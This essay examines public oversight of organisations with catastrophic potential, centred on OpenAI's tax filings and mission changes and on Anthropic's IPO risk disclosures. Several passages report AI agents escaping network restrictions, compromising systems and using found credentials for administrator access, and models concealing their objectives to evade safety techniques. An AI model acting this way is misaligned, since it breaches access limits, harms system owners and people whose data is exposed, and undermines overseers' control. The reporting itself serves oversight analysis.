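# Public oversight of organisations that could bring large benefits or cause catastrophic harm

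## What public oversight is and what it has to achieve

Public oversight is the practice of watching an organisation on the public's behalf, with some power to make it explain itself or change course. It is hardest when the organisation's work could help very many people but could also end in catastrophe. Such organisations include operators of nuclear plants, aircraft makers, drug companies and, more recently, the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, studies how nonprofits answer for their conduct. In a February 2026 article for The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers, he described the makeover of OpenAI, one of these AI companies, as "a test case for how we, as a society, oversee" organisations capable of both enormous benefit and catastrophic harm.

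OpenAI makes the chatbot ChatGPT. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, and in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise the money that large AI models require. Since October 2025, following an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it has consisted of a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation and a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The Foundation took a 26% stake in the Group and, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, appoints all of the Group's directors and can replace them at any time.

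Ebrahim noticed that the word "safely" was missing from the mission statement in OpenAI's latest tax filing. He wrote that OpenAI's board had apparently abandoned its mission of safety and that the two attorneys general had let that happen. Whether it is fair to blame these overseers depends on what an overseer ought to be able to do, and less has been written about that than one might expect. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (2023), a study of how the US Congress supervises the executive branch, says that scholars have largely neglected the question of what oversight is.

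### Oversight, disclosure, accountability and control

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines human oversight of machines as supervision, typically with the authority to influence what the system does or what effects it has. It argues that a mere observer is not an effective overseer, because an observer can only watch a risk come true. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) similarly divides oversight into understanding a process and exercising informed control over it. It calls the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets the "oversight gap". Both definitions carry over fairly easily from machines to organisations.

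Disclosure means publishing information or giving it to an authority. Ebrahim could spot the missing word because the Internal Revenue Service makes such filings public. But a public filing doesn't give readers the right to question the board, and it can't by itself stop the organisation from acting.

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For example, after a factory explosion, a labour inspectorate summons the director, who must hand over the maintenance records and answer questions about them. The inspectorate finds neglect and fines the company. If it could not question the director, it would only be receiving a report, and if no fine were possible, the director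 would have less reason to take the hearing seriously. Consequences must be possible under Bovens's definition, but they need not be legal penalties. An ombudsman who cannot fine anyone may still obtain redress, and bad publicity can end a career. Transparency alone does not meet the definition, because it does not necessarily lead any particular forum to scrutinise the actor.

Bovens uses "control" to mean "having power over" someone. Accountability is one form of control. A law that caps how much toxic gas a factory may store is another, because it directs the factory's conduct in advance without requiring anyone to explain their actions. Accountability mostly concerns past conduct, but it can also shape future conduct, because people who expect to be questioned adjust what they do.

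These distinctions help in assessing Ebrahim's two objections to OpenAI. He takes the Foundation's 26% stake to mean that it gave up nearly three-quarters of its control. That seems too quick, because the Foundation's right to appoint and remove every director does not depend on the size of its stake. His other objection is stronger. When he wrote, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the Group's board, so nearly the same people were giving the explanations and judging them. The Foundation has formal control but lacks a separate forum to judge those explanations.

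The opposite defect is giving a person the blame but no control. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a reviewer who must check three hundred proposals a day from an automated loan-servicing system and who approves some that wrongly freeze customers' accounts. The book uses a borrowed phrase, "moral crumple zone", for a human whose role is to absorb responsibility for a failure without the authority or information to prevent it. The company that deployed the system remains legally accountable, and the reviewer's signatures show only that it designed its oversight badly.

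### Police patrols and fire alarms

An overseer also has to find out when something is wrong. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways in which the US Congress does this with federal agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for problems themselves, whether or not anyone has complained. They read documents, commission scientific studies, observe work in the field and hold hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, they rely on citizens and interest groups to find problems. They give these groups access to information and the standing to challenge decisions in court, and step in when someone reports a problem.

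Legislators have good reasons to prefer responding to complaints ("fire alarms") over routinely monitoring agencies ("police patrols"). *Introduction to the American Political Process* (Magazinnik, 2020), a lecture course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lists the main ones: interest groups bear the cost of monitoring, and politicians spend their time only on matters their constituents care about, for which they can then claim credit. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that Congress may still have its agencies under control even if it seldom patrols. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) is less favourable, noting that routine monitoring wins few votes while alarms make headlines. The contrast may be overstated, since *Keeping tabs on the executive* found, in an exploratory analysis, that Congress oversees the executive far more often, and in more ways, than scholars had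 supposed.

Each method has a weakness. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, point out that patrols take time and effort and undo part of the reason for delegating work to specialists. Relying on the specialists' own reports takes less effort, but specialists may be reluctant to reveal what they know. An informed outsider may mislead the overseer for private ends. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, a comment on their model, observes that people who raise alarms are by definition affected by the decision, so an overseer cannot just take their word. She concludes from the model that an overseer has grounds to believe them if they must give something up to raise the alarm, if they would suffer for lying, or if their interests are known to match the overseer's.

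Lupia and McCubbins also argue that an overseer has in effect abdicated if it knows too little to tell beneficial acts from harmful ones, even if it keeps every legal power to reward and punish.

Fire alarms, which rely on people to complain to overseers, work less well for catastrophic risks. If an agency wrongly refuses someone a pension, that person knows about the refusal and can complain, and Congress can still correct the mistake. People living beside a dangerous plant have nothing to complain about until it fails. Before then, only people with inside knowledge can raise an alarm, and they often depend on the organisation for their living. If they keep quiet, only a patrol, in which overseers look for problems themselves, will find the danger.

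### The two errors

An overseer can go wrong by blocking something beneficial or by allowing a disaster. If the benefit is small, as with a toy that might contain lead paint, little is lost by banning it at the first doubt. If the possible harm is small, the overseer can approve nearly everything and deal with complaints later. Neither policy works when both the benefit and the possible harm are large.

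Suppose, for illustration, that a hundred projects come up for approval. Ninety-five are sound and would each save 1,000 lives, while five have a hidden flaw and would each kill 10,000 people. Approving all of them would save 95,000 lives and kill 50,000 people, a net gain of 45,000 lives. Refusing all of them would prevent every disaster but save nobody. A review that caught four of the five flawed projects and wrongly stopped five sound ones would save 90,000 lives and allow 10,000 deaths, a net gain of 80,000. The review makes both kinds of error but still does far better than either policy that eliminates one kind. The harm from delay should also be counted, since patients may die while a sound medicine waits for approval.

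But wrongly approving a project can do far more harm than wrongly refusing one. If each flawed project would kill ten million people instead of 10,000, the same review would be worse than refusing every project, because the one flawed project it misses would kill more people than the sound ones save. To do better, it would have to miss fewer than about one flawed project in 550. A large enough harm can therefore justify a general halt, but the halt loses the benefits of sound projects until better checks allow them to go ahead. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who holds the power to stop AI projects, describes the same trade-off for any rule that triggers a stop, since a low threshold disrupts safe work and a high one lets dangerous work through. Reducing both errors takes better information and better judgement, or a milder response than refusal,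 such as a small trial or a pause for a specific check.

### The five tests

To keep both errors rare, an overseer must be able to see the problem, because nobody acts on a danger they have no evidence of. It must understand what it sees well enough to tell a real fault from a harmless oddity. It must judge independently, since an overseer who gains from a particular answer will tend to find it. It must also be able to change the outcome, and it must do all this before the harm is irreversible.

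Other writers list similar conditions. Sterz and colleagues say that a person overseeing a machine needs sufficient knowledge of the situation, the power to make a difference, control over their own actions and fitting intentions. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who write about institutions, ask for information, authority, independence and time. Three of the four authors work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend, and they concede that the theories behind their proposals do not show that the proposals will work. Still, the conditions depend little on anyone's data, because they follow from what it takes to stop a danger that somebody else is creating.

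Seeing what is happening and understanding it are separate requirements, as an incident at OpenAI in 2026 shows. AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) got around network restrictions during the company's internal training and security evaluations, and compromised parts of its systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May, but Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July.

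An invented case illustrates all five tests. A chemical plant makes an ingredient that hospitals need for a common antibiotic. One of its tanks holds a toxic gas, and a relief valve is supposed to vent the tank safely if the contents overheat. Only one engineer, who has redone an old calculation, knows that the valve is too small for the worst case.

The plant's annual safety report correctly lists the valve as installed and tested. An inspector on patrol confirms that it opens at the right pressure. Neither the report's readers nor the inspector can see the fault, because the valve is inadequate only for a reaction that has not yet happened. The engineer could raise the alarm but might lose the job for doing so. By Bawn's reasoning, that risk makes a warning more believable, but it also discourages the engineer from giving one.

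Suppose the engineer sends the calculation to the safety agency anyway. If the agency employs no specialist in runaway reactions, it cannot tell whether the calculation reveals a lethal fault or rests on an overcautious assumption. It might ask the consultant who approved the valve ten years ago, who understands the calculation but has good reason to defend the original design. If it instead finds an expert with no ties to the company who confirms the fault, it may still only be able to send a letter of advice. Even if it can order a shutdown, it may have to give sixty days' notice, and the plant runs its next high-temperature batch in three weeks.

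The engineer may also be wrong. If so, a shutdown would needlessly cut off the supply of the antibiotic, so the independent expert matters as much to the hospitals as to the neighbours.

No single body has to pass all five tests. An engineer can notice a problem, an outside expert can judge it and an agency can order the shutdown, provided that each passes on what they know in time. Rosenbacke and colleagues find this connection missing in frontier AI, where the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop "sit in different hands". The whole process is also less likely to succeed than any one step. If each of the five steps independently succeeded nine times in ten, the whole would succeed about 59% of the time; at eight times in ten, it would succeed about 33% of the time. Doing more at one step, such as publishing more documents, cannot make up for the absence of another.

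### Why accidents may teach too late

Many safety systems grew out of accidents. After a crash, investigators recover the aircraft's flight recorder and work out what failed, and airlines and manufacturers change the procedure or the part. Rosenbacke and colleagues collect fifty older mechanisms for checking and stopping decisions. They observe that such mechanisms in science, banking, aviation and medicine failed at times, and that people rebuilt them with the failure in mind. Learning this way involves terrible losses, but it works as long as each accident is limited, investigators can find its cause, and later flights can benefit from the lesson.

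An irreversible catastrophe removes the last of these conditions and perhaps the others too. People learn the lesson when there is nothing left to apply it to, or when the damage has spread too far to undo. Fines and dismissals afterwards may be just, but they do not repair the harm, so oversight that relies on accountability alone can prevent such a catastrophe only through fear of the consequences.

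A clean safety record is also weaker evidence than it appears. If each plant in a group had a 9.5% risk of disaster every year, about one in twenty would still run for thirty years without one. A new technology has a shorter record, and it may change so quickly that last year's record covers a different machine.

Near misses can partly take the place of accidents as a source of lessons, since they reveal a weakness with bearable harm. They help only if somebody reports them and somebody else understands them, and they may not resemble the disaster that follows. The OpenAI incident was a near miss. The company stopped it, but according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, a scientific panel on AI established by the UN General Assembly concluded that this offers no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems. An overseer of such systems therefore has to act on designs, test results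 and early warnings, which will often fall short of proof.

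## What a charity's tax filing shows

Charities in the United States pay no income tax on the money they use for their purpose, and their donors can usually deduct what they give. In return, most charities must tell the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) every year, on Form 990, what they did and where the money went. Anyone may read this information return. Ebrahim noticed that the word "safely" was missing from one of these forms. OpenAI's forms make up an unusually long record, with nine filings in one format covering 2016 to 2024 and a tenth, for 2025, that came to light in December 2026.

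### Who files and who may read it

How much a charity has to report depends on its size. *Openai Inc*, a page in the nonprofit database run by the investigative newsroom ProPublica, lists the limits. An organisation with revenue under $200,000 and assets under $500,000 may file a shorter form, and one that takes in less than $50,000 only has to send an electronic postcard confirming that it still exists. The rest file the full form, except churches, which don't have to file, and private foundations, which use a separate form.

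Unlike an ordinary company, whose tax return is confidential, a charity must let the public inspect its return, because taxpayers in effect help pay for its work. The IRS also releases these filings in bulk. The public can inspect a charity's original application for tax exemption too. According to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, OpenAI's 2016 application listed a $10 million loan from Sam Altman, then one of four founding directors and now the chief executive. OpenAI must also file copies of its tax return, Form 990, with California and Delaware, the two states whose attorneys general supervise it.

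### What the form reveals

A charity's tax filing shows a good deal about who runs it. OpenAI's *Form 990* for 2023 shows that the nonprofit had three voting directors at the end of that year. Its *Form 990* for 2024 shows nine a year later, eight of whom OpenAI counted as independent.

The pay table shows that all eight received money from related organisations, between $53,494 and $143,702 each, and nothing from the nonprofit itself. The IRS lets directors take reasonable fees for board service and still count as independent, so OpenAI broke no rule. But companies under the board's control were paying these directors, which matters when judging the board's independence.

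Altman's pay for 2024 was $65,638, plus $48,036 in other compensation. Neither sum includes "profits interests", which are rights to part of a company's future profits and the kind of pay most likely to affect a person's judgement. OpenAI reported that three people in the table held such interests in a related organisation. The IRS tells filers to list the people concerned and the amounts, but OpenAI gave neither, explaining that the interests have a liquidation value of zero on the day the company grants them.

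A charity must answer several yes-or-no questions about its dealings with insiders. It must disclose whether it gave an insider more than their services or property were worth (an "excess benefit"), and whether it made loans to directors or large donors or did business with them, their relatives or companies they own. OpenAI answered no to all of these questions for 2023 and 2024, whereas ProPublica flags conflict-of-interest transactions in the filings for 2016 and 2017. The questions cover deals to which the charity itself was a party, so a deal between a director's firm and a subsidiary can fall outside them. Some dealings of OpenAI's insiders became public only at a trial.

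In its schedule of related organisations for 2024, OpenAI listed thirteen entities, including subsidiaries in Ireland, Singapore, France, Japan, Britain and Canada. It described the activity of each as "Research and Technology" and left the columns for income, assets and percentage owned empty.

Filings give much more detail about grants. A charity must name each US organisation to which it gave more than $5,000 and state the purpose, so anyone can check the grants with the recipients. OpenAI's nonprofit gave away $7.6 million in 2024, of which about $6.3 million (82%) went to AI safety. The largest part, $4.9 million, paid for what OpenAI calls superalignment research, which looks for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley received the most, at $950,000 each.

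The balance sheet is much less informative. It shows assets of $14.7 million at the end of 2024, nearly all in cash, although the nonprofit controlled a company that investors had valued at $157 billion that autumn. It lists investments as zero. In a note, OpenAI explained that the nonprofit had a small investment interest in its companies and a right to all profits above the caps on what investors and employees could receive, but it did not put a value on that right.

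### What the form leaves out

The IRS uses Form 990 to judge whether a charity deserves its tax exemption, and it chose the questions for that purpose. A charity has to state whether it ran a hospital, held a conservation easement or received payments for indoor tanning. The form has no questions about whether the charity's products are safe, what its tests found or whether anything went wrong. A charity that develops AI could lose control of a system and truthfully complete that year's form without mentioning it.

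A charity may volunteer such information in the description of its programmes. In its description, OpenAI reported that it had formed a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, that the committee had worked for 90 days on recommendations in five areas, and that the nonprofit and its companies had adopted them. It did not set out the recommendations or mention any release that the committee had delayed. The filer chooses what goes into this description, so if it mentions no problem, readers cannot tell whether there was one.

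The questions about policies have a similar weakness. OpenAI confirmed that it had a written whistleblower policy, but the form has no place to report whether any employee used it or what happened next. Filers must also explain how the public can obtain their governing documents, conflict-of-interest policy and financial statements. In 2016 OpenAI answered that they were available on request, according to Civic Intelligence, a site that republishes filing data. For 2024 it answered that no documents were available "except as required by law".

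The widest gap in the public record opened when OpenAI's work moved into its subsidiary. The nonprofit's 2016 filing listed a cloud computing bill of $2.3 million, which gave a fair indication of how much research it was doing. In 2018 the nonprofit spent $51.5 million, and readers could look up what its leading researchers earned. OpenAI created the for-profit in 2019. By 2022, the year it launched ChatGPT, the nonprofit's spending had fallen to $1.3 million, according to ProPublica's figures, and in 2024 the nonprofit had one employee. The filings showed less as the organisation grew because the staff and computers belonged to a different legal entity, so OpenAI did not have to conceal anything.

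The filing describes the parent but includes almost nothing about how the parent supervises the company. In Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026), campaigners who follow the restructuring saw early signs that the OpenAI Foundation was not overseeing the company as closely as the restructuring agreements intended, but noted that much of the relevant information was not public. Form 990 is unlikely to supply it, because the IRS does not ask what a parent's directors demanded of a subsidiary or refused to allow.

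### OpenAI's mission in nine filings

Every filer must briefly describe its mission on the first page and again above its list of programmes. In the blog post *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Willison (2026) extracted OpenAI's mission description for each year from 2016 to 2024 and tracked the edits.

OpenAI's original answer had four elements. OpenAI wanted to advance "digital intelligence" in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". It would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It wanted to help the world build "safe AI technology" and spread the benefits widely, and it intended to share its plans and capabilities openly. The table shows what later happened to each element.

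| Filings for | Main change | Refers to safety | "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, 2017 | Original wording | Yes ("safe AI technology") | Yes |
| 2018, 2019 | Drops the intention to share plans and capabilities openly | Yes | Yes |
| 2020 | Drops "as a whole" after "humanity" | Yes | Yes |
| 2021 | OpenAI will itself build general-purpose AI and "responsibly deploy" safe technology | Yes | Yes |
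| 2022, 2023 | Adds "safely" before "benefits humanity" | Yes, twice | Yes |
| 2024 | Replaces everything with one sentence | No | No |

In its 2024 tax filing, OpenAI says its mission is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

Gioino (2026) wrongly reports in the Fortune article *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that every earlier filing contained the word "safely". Only the forms for 2022 and 2023 did, although all the forms before those referred to safe technology. The count in the title is also wrong, because the filings contain six versions and therefore five changes.

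The forms are also a poor guide to when OpenAI's aims changed, if they did. The 2024 form covers the calendar year 2024, but Altman signed it on 17 November 2025, and it carries the name OpenAI Foundation, which the nonprofit adopted only on 28 October 2025. The new mission sentence may therefore describe the organisation after the restructuring. But OpenAI had already used almost the same words in its Charter, a statement of principles it published in April 2018. For several years, it described its mission differently on its website and in its IRS filings.

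### Whether the missing word shows a change of priorities

In *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*, the version of his article on Tufts University's website, Ebrahim concludes that the deletions "explicitly signal" that OpenAI is putting profits ahead of the safety of its products. That conclusion follows only if several premises hold.

He is right that OpenAI deleted its commitments to safety and to being free of financial pressure, but it deleted them only from the mission line. Further down the same form, OpenAI said it created the Safety and Security Committee because of the importance of AI that "safely benefits humanity". That passage may be left over from an older draft, so it doesn't prove much, but it makes the form harder to read as a deliberate renunciation of safety.

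Ebrahim also assumes that the mission line states what the organisation is committed to, and he regards the forms as a way for nonprofits to signal their missions to the world. Willison goes further and gives the line legal weight, because the IRS can use it to assess whether a nonprofit is keeping to its mission and deserves its tax exemption. But the IRS asks only for a brief description of the mission "or most significant activities", and a charity does not change its legal purposes by rewording it. Those purposes are set out in its certificate of incorporation, the founding document it files with the state.

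The IRS asks separately about significant changes to such governing documents. OpenAI answered yes for 2024, and the only change it described was its new name. This gives no sign that the legal purpose changed, but it is not very reassuring, because the answer doesn't mention the new structure that OpenAI announced on the same day as the name.

Even if the mission line expressed a commitment, Ebrahim would still need to link the words to OpenAI's conduct. OpenAI added "safely" in the form for 2022. If removing the word shows that safety lost priority, adding it should show that safety had gained priority, and few of the company's critics would accept that. Words on a form are easy to add or remove, and OpenAI's replies are just as easy to make. According to Gioino, OpenAI explained that it had rephrased its mission and planned to pursue it "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI". Ebrahim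 acknowledges that OpenAI still names safety on its website as something the mission requires. These statements show little more than that OpenAI still talks about safety.

His argument is stronger on money. In late 2024 investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI on the condition that the money would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company, with no cap on profits. After that, OpenAI could hardly keep describing itself as unconstrained by a need for financial return. The phrase had been awkward since 2019, when OpenAI promised Microsoft up to 100 times its initial investment. Deleting it made the filing more accurate. The deletion is decent evidence that profit matters more to OpenAI than it did in 2016, but it doesn't show that OpenAI cares less about safety.

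OpenAI's conduct would be better evidence than either side's wording, and a little is known about it. Ebrahim cites a report by the technology newsletter Platformer that OpenAI disbanded its "mission alignment" team. The grants for AI safety research count in OpenAI's favour, although they date from before the restructuring and $6.3 million is a small sum for an organisation that raises billions. Neither fact settles the matter. It would help to have a record of how much the company spends on safety work, what its tests found and which releases it held back as a result.

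Ebrahim also argues, without guessing at motives, that it will be hard to hold the boards of the Foundation and the company accountable for safety because neither organisation's mission mentions it. In Bovens's terms, a forum needs a standard to judge by, and the old wording supplied one. This seems right but incomplete, because the restructuring agreement also contains safety conditions, which Ebrahim lists, and an attorney general would rather rely on those than on a line in a tax form.

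### The filing for 2025

The nonprofit that controls OpenAI is still a tax-exempt charity and still has to file, so Gioino was wrong to describe the 2024 form as the last in which OpenAI claimed tax-exempt status. The nonprofit's 2025 form, which The New York Times obtained, is far more startling than the 2024 one.

The Foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Of this, $140.2 billion was equity and $26.8 billion was rights to further shares. A year earlier, the Foundation had reported assets of $14.7 million. Most of the difference comes from the restructuring, which turned an unvalued claim on distant profits into shares with a price. That price is an estimate, because OpenAI's shares do not yet trade on a stock exchange.

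These holdings make the Foundation the largest charity in the United States by assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations during 2025, five times as much as the year before and about one four-thousandth of what it owned at the end of the year. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) had reported awards to 208 nonprofits that December, so on this point the tax filing mainly confirmed what a press release had already announced.

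The comparison is a little unfair to the Foundation, which had held the shares for only two months and would have to sell some before it could spend the money. Its giving has also grown. 金融界 reports that in the eight months to early December 2026, the Foundation approved $1 billion in grant commitments and paid out several hundred million dollars.

The law does not require the Foundation to give more, because the IRS does not class it as a private foundation. A private foundation must generally pay out about 5% of its investment assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion on $167 billion. It also usually may not hold more than 20% of a business, counting its insiders' shares, and the Foundation holds 26% of OpenAI Group. *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, a paper by Aprill from the nonprofit law programme at the University of California, Los Angeles, explains why the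 Foundation still qualifies as a public charity.

A charity can qualify for public charity status based on where its income comes from, regardless of how much it owns. At least a third of that income must come from broad public support, measured over five years, and OpenAI reported 98.8% in its form for 2023. The test made sense for charities that live on donations, but it is less informative about one whose wealth is almost entirely shares in a single company.

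### A delay of up to 22 months

A charity that reports by calendar year has until 15 May to file, and an automatic extension moves the deadline to 15 November. OpenAI tends to use nearly all of the extension. According to Civic Intelligence's data, it signed its form for 2018 on 15 November 2019 and its form for 2023 on 13 November 2024. In 2025, 15 November fell on a Saturday, and OpenAI signed on Monday 17 November.

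Suppose the nonprofit's board made a decision in January 2024. The form covers the whole year, so nobody could complete it before 31 December. Preparation and the extension took until 17 November 2025, 22 months after the decision. A decision made in December 2024 would have appeared in the same form after 11 months. For events spread evenly over the year, the average delay would be about 16.5 months, or longer if the IRS or a database took time to publish the form.

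The delay in filing hardly matters for a scholarship fund, but an organisation whose technology changes within months may have changed substantially by the time it files. OpenAI's engineers saw unauthorised traffic from its AI agents in May 2026. Even if Form 990 had a box for such incidents, OpenAI would not have had to fill it in until November 2027.

### Who checks the form

The people who complete the form are the first to check it. Altman signed OpenAI's form under penalty of perjury. An outside accounting firm prepared it, relying on information from OpenAI. OpenAI reported that an audit committee made up only of independent directors approved the form before all the directors received a copy.

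An independent audit of the accounts would add to what the filing shows, but Form 990 does not itself require one. For 2023 OpenAI reported that its nonprofit was included in a consolidated independent audit. For 2024 it reported that the nonprofit had neither been included in such an audit nor been audited separately. In the explanatory notes, it gave no reason for the change.

After that, the task falls to the IRS. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has reviewed this work several times. In 2002 it advised caution about the spending figures in these forms because charities had wide discretion in dividing their costs between programmes, management and fundraising. Two charities that spent their money in the same way could therefore report it differently.

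A 2014 GAO report found that the IRS examined 0.71% of charities in 2013, down from 0.81% in 2011. At that rate, an average charity could expect an examination about once in 140 years. But the IRS doesn't pick returns at random, and it is more likely to examine a charity with $167 billion than a small one.

In 2016 the IRS began to score returns by computer for signs of non-compliance, to help pick which ones to examine. GAO reviewed the results in 2020 and found that returns with higher scores were no more likely to need correction. Anyone can also send the IRS a complaint about a charity, which is a fire alarm in McCubbins and Schwartz's sense. But outsiders can complain only about what they can see, and for many charities that is little more than the form.

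The penalties for a late or incomplete form are small for a large organisation. The statute sets a fine of $100 a day, up to $50,000, for charities with gross receipts above $1 million. For smaller charities the fine is $20 a day, up to $10,000 or 5% of receipts, whichever is less. The IRS adjusts all these sums for inflation. OpenAI's nonprofit, which controlled one of the most valuable private companies in the world, had gross receipts of $691,271 in 2024, so the lower fine would have applied to it.

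A charity that fails to file for three years in a row automatically loses its tax exemption, and anyone who knowingly signs a false return commits a crime. An insider who takes an excess benefit owes a tax of 25% of it, and another 200% if they do not give it back. These heavier sanctions protect honest reporting or the charity's money. None of them would let the IRS stop a dangerous project, which a charity can report accurately and on time.

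### What the form is good for

Form 990 is most useful for matters that change slowly and appear in the accounts. The IRS asks every charity much the same questions each year, so a reader can compare the answers from different years and see what has changed. Ebrahim and Willison found the change in OpenAI's mission this way, without the company's help. A website can change without leaving a trace, but old filings stay available, with the name of the officer who signed them.

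A filing can also help an overseer with legal powers decide what to investigate first. After reading OpenAI's form for 2024, an attorney general could ask who held the profits interests, what they were worth by the end of the year, why the accounts were no longer included in the consolidated audit, and whether the board had voted on the new mission sentence or an accountant had copied it from the website. A member of the public can ask the same questions, but OpenAI does not have to answer them.

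## What companies must tell investors and the public

OpenAI's staff and computers belong to a private company, and private companies publish far less than charities do. In the United States, a private company can raise billions of dollars from wealthy and professional investors without publishing its accounts. Those investors can insist on seeing the accounts before they invest, but the public has no such right.

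This changes when a company holds an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. It must then register the shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on Form S-1, which is mainly a prospectus that buyers use to judge the investment. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude and is a close rival of OpenAI, published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. It priced the shares at $83 on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026), and trading began the next day (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). The sale raised $81 billion, more than any earlier IPO, and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026).

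OpenAI's prospectus is not public. The company had submitted a draft to the SEC by 8 June 2026 (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*), but companies may submit drafts confidentially and need not publish until 15 days before they start presenting the offering to investors. Anthropic submitted its draft on 1 June, and the public could first read the prospectus 147 days later, 23 days before the pricing. In September Altman ruled out an OpenAI listing in 2026, partly because of the work that safety would require (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). That may be a good reason to wait, but waiting also delays when OpenAI must describe its risks to the public.

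### What counts as material

A company selling shares must disclose material facts. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. The Court added in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both how probable it is and how much it would matter. A lawsuit with a 1% chance of costing $1 billion has an expected cost of $10 million. That is important to investors in a company worth $50 million, but probably not to investors in Anthropic, which is worth 150,000 times the expected cost.

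Buyers can recover their losses from the company if the registration statement contains a material falsehood or omits something they needed to know to avoid being misled. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they can show that they took reasonable care. A deliberate falsehood is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

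The SEC does not vouch for the contents of a prospectus. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". SEC staff read the drafts and send the company questions, which they later publish along with the answers, but they do not test AI models. Outside auditors check the financial statements but not the description of the risks.

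### How harm to outsiders enters a prospectus

SEC rules require a company to describe the factors that make an investment in it speculative or risky. Harm to anyone else belongs in that list only if it could cost investors money. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes passages in which Anthropic repeatedly described a danger to the world and then said that it "could adversely affect our business". Anthropic also listed accidents at other AI companies, because public anger and new rules would affect the whole industry.

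Requiring companies to disclose risks to investors works well enough as a way to inform the public about many dangers, since a company that poisons its customers will soon lose them. It works badly for data centres. Anthropic warned that data centres had caused controversy over land, water, power and the environment, and that regulators might impose new requirements or charges. Suppose a data centre drains a town's wells. If the regulator does nothing, the town is worse off than if the operator had to pay, but investors have less to fear and the company has less to disclose.

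The gap also widens with the size of the harm. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares, but they don't have to pay the company's debts. Suppose an accident has a 1% chance of happening and would do $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the owners of a company worth $1.5 trillion can expect to lose at most 1% of that value, or $15 billion. If the damage were ten times as large, the expected damage would be $1 trillion, but the owners' expected loss would still be at most $15 billion. A prospectus therefore doesn't need to distinguish a disaster that would make the company worthless from a much larger one.

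A pension fund with shares in thousands of companies would lose far more from such an accident than its stake in Anthropic, and its members could die. But the disclosure rules concern the risks of investing in the shares on offer, so the fund has to assess the wider risks itself.

### What Anthropic told investors

Six weeks before Anthropic's IPO filing, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how lawyers would word a warning that their client might end civilisation. Ortutay found that risk factors fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the prospectus of the rocket and AI company SpaceX. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risk factors, about four and a half times as many as in Meta's filing. At 250 words a minute, they would take more than four and a half hours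 to read.

Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also said that its own models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so it might become less able to measure whether they behave as intended. The models write a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and increasingly do its research, including its safety research, which a badly behaved model could undermine. Anthropic acknowledged that capabilities might advance faster than its safety measures.

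Readers can't easily tell from such warnings how likely the company thinks a disaster is. Companies have good reason to list every danger they can think of, because investors who lose money on a disclosed risk will struggle to show that the company misled them. Statements about past events are better evidence, since others can check them. According to Mills, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In one incident, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and accessed an individual's personal information.

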